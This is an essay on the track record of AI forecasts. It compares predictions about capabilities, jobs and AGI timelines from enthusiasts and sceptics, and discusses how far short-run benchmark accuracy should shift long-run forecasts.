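Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18. The rule works for capabilities that were already improving fast, but it doesn't excuse Musk's forecast, whose deadline passed almost a year ago. A reader commenting on Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, recalled Amodei saying in 2023 that something much like AGI was two or three years away. That period ended in August 2026 without a system that meets the expert panel's definition.

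Predictions about jobs have done worse than predictions about ability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. That increase counts against his forecast as a prediction about jobs, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than doctors, since hospitals could need more radiologists even if it did.

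Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Chivers (2026) reported in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that in April 2026 economists were still largely sceptical that AI had affected employment, though they had begun to take the possibility seriously. There are two partial exceptions, both drawn from the panel's paper. It cites evidence that companies were hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, and the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom produced about half of American growth in early 2025. That growth came largely from investment in AI, such as building data centres, rather than from AI taking over much of the economy's work.

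An analysis for Open Philanthropy found the same split in an earlier Metaculus tournament. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other indicators, though economic ones to a lesser extent. But revenue has since grown faster than even optimists expected.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have done badly on reasoning, mathematics and code. Bender and Koller claimed that a pure language model could not do simple sums, which proved false the same year. Yann LeCun argued that accumulating errors would ruin long outputs, but the long proofs of 2026 contradict this. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. According to Todd, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

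Forecasting itself is another example. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that this had probably been true at the time, but that models had since come close. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses an early 2026 survey in which superforecasters' median date for AI to beat them on a standard test was 2028, but by July the two were already statistically level.

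Sceptics have been right about physical work. LeCun's remark about the dishwasher still holds for general-purpose robots, and no system learns to drive as quickly as a teenager. Self-driving cars have also had to expand one city at a time. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee said that AI capability grows quickly but is put to use slowly. He expected regulation and other practical barriers to keep driverless cars below 7 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027.

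But LeCun's remark describes the present, so it can't be proved wrong until a robot can do the dishes. He also predicted that LLMs would be obsolete by 2030 and that everyone would see the need for a new paradigm by early 2027. Both predictions are still open, though the second deadline is only weeks away. The sceptics have been right about robots so far, but that lends little support to their view of superintelligence, because they expected the same lack of understanding of the world to hold models back in mathematics, and it did not.

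### The postponement of *AI 2027*

In November 2025, after Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his predicted dates later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the matter was settled and AGI would not arrive in 2027 or at any time in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He added that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade. That roughly matched Kokotajlo's view, since his median for AGI was then around the end of 2030.

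Marcus treated one of the AI Futures Project's revisions to its forecast as a concession. That reading quickly went out of date, because the project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. The forecasters were following the evidence and could be expected to revise their dates again.

Marcus's own forecast may still turn out right. The AI Futures Project's change of mind doesn't mean AGI has arrived, so calling him wrong about AGI today would repeat the mistake he made in 2025.

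Many other people's views swung the same way. Enthusiasts had hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. During 2025 it became apparent that this was happening less than they had hoped, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, and forecasts moved later. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that October but was marvelling at them two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Forecasters who follow new models closely can easily revise their forecasts too much.

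### What accuracy on benchmarks is worth

So far, accuracy on short-run AI questions gives little guidance on whose superintelligence forecasts to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 2022 tournament compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about catastrophic risk, rather than arrival dates, and found no reliable link.

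One reason is that people with late dates don't always expect slow benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, whose dates differed largely because Erdil thought benchmark scores were a poor measure of progress towards AGI. If both expect high scores, high scores can't decide between them. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. For any result E,

$$\frac{P(\text{early}\mid E)}{P(\text{late}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{early})}{P(\text{late})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{early})}{P(E\mid \text{late})}$$

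where "early" and "late" are two possible arrival periods for superintelligence. Suppose someone gives an early arrival a 20 percent chance. If a high FrontierMath score was twice as likely in an early world as in a late one, seeing it raises that chance to 33 percent. If it was only a tenth more likely, the chance rises to about 22 percent. A second benchmark adds less than the first, because the same improvement in models lifts both.

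Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. AI systems now match superforecasters, but they have shown this on ordinary questions that resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to learn how that performance declines on other kinds of questions. Neither people nor AI systems have a comparable record on decade-long forecasts about AI.

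Forecasters who expect slow progress still have reason to revise their forecasts, because most of their errors since 2022 have underestimated progress. They can correct some of these errors with arithmetic. For example, anyone who extrapolated time horizons at METR's original rate can use the recent rate instead, which roughly halves the wait. This correction matters much less for a forecast of 2050 that rests on other reasons.

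Whether a late forecast needs a larger revision depends on the reason for it. Some panellists in 2025 thought AI could not solve a Millennium problem without a new paradigm, but one company's AI solved one with existing methods within about a year. That reason therefore no longer supports a forecast of AGI in 2050. Forecasters who expect a long wait because open-ended work is hard to grade, or because robots are clumsy, have faced much less contrary evidence.
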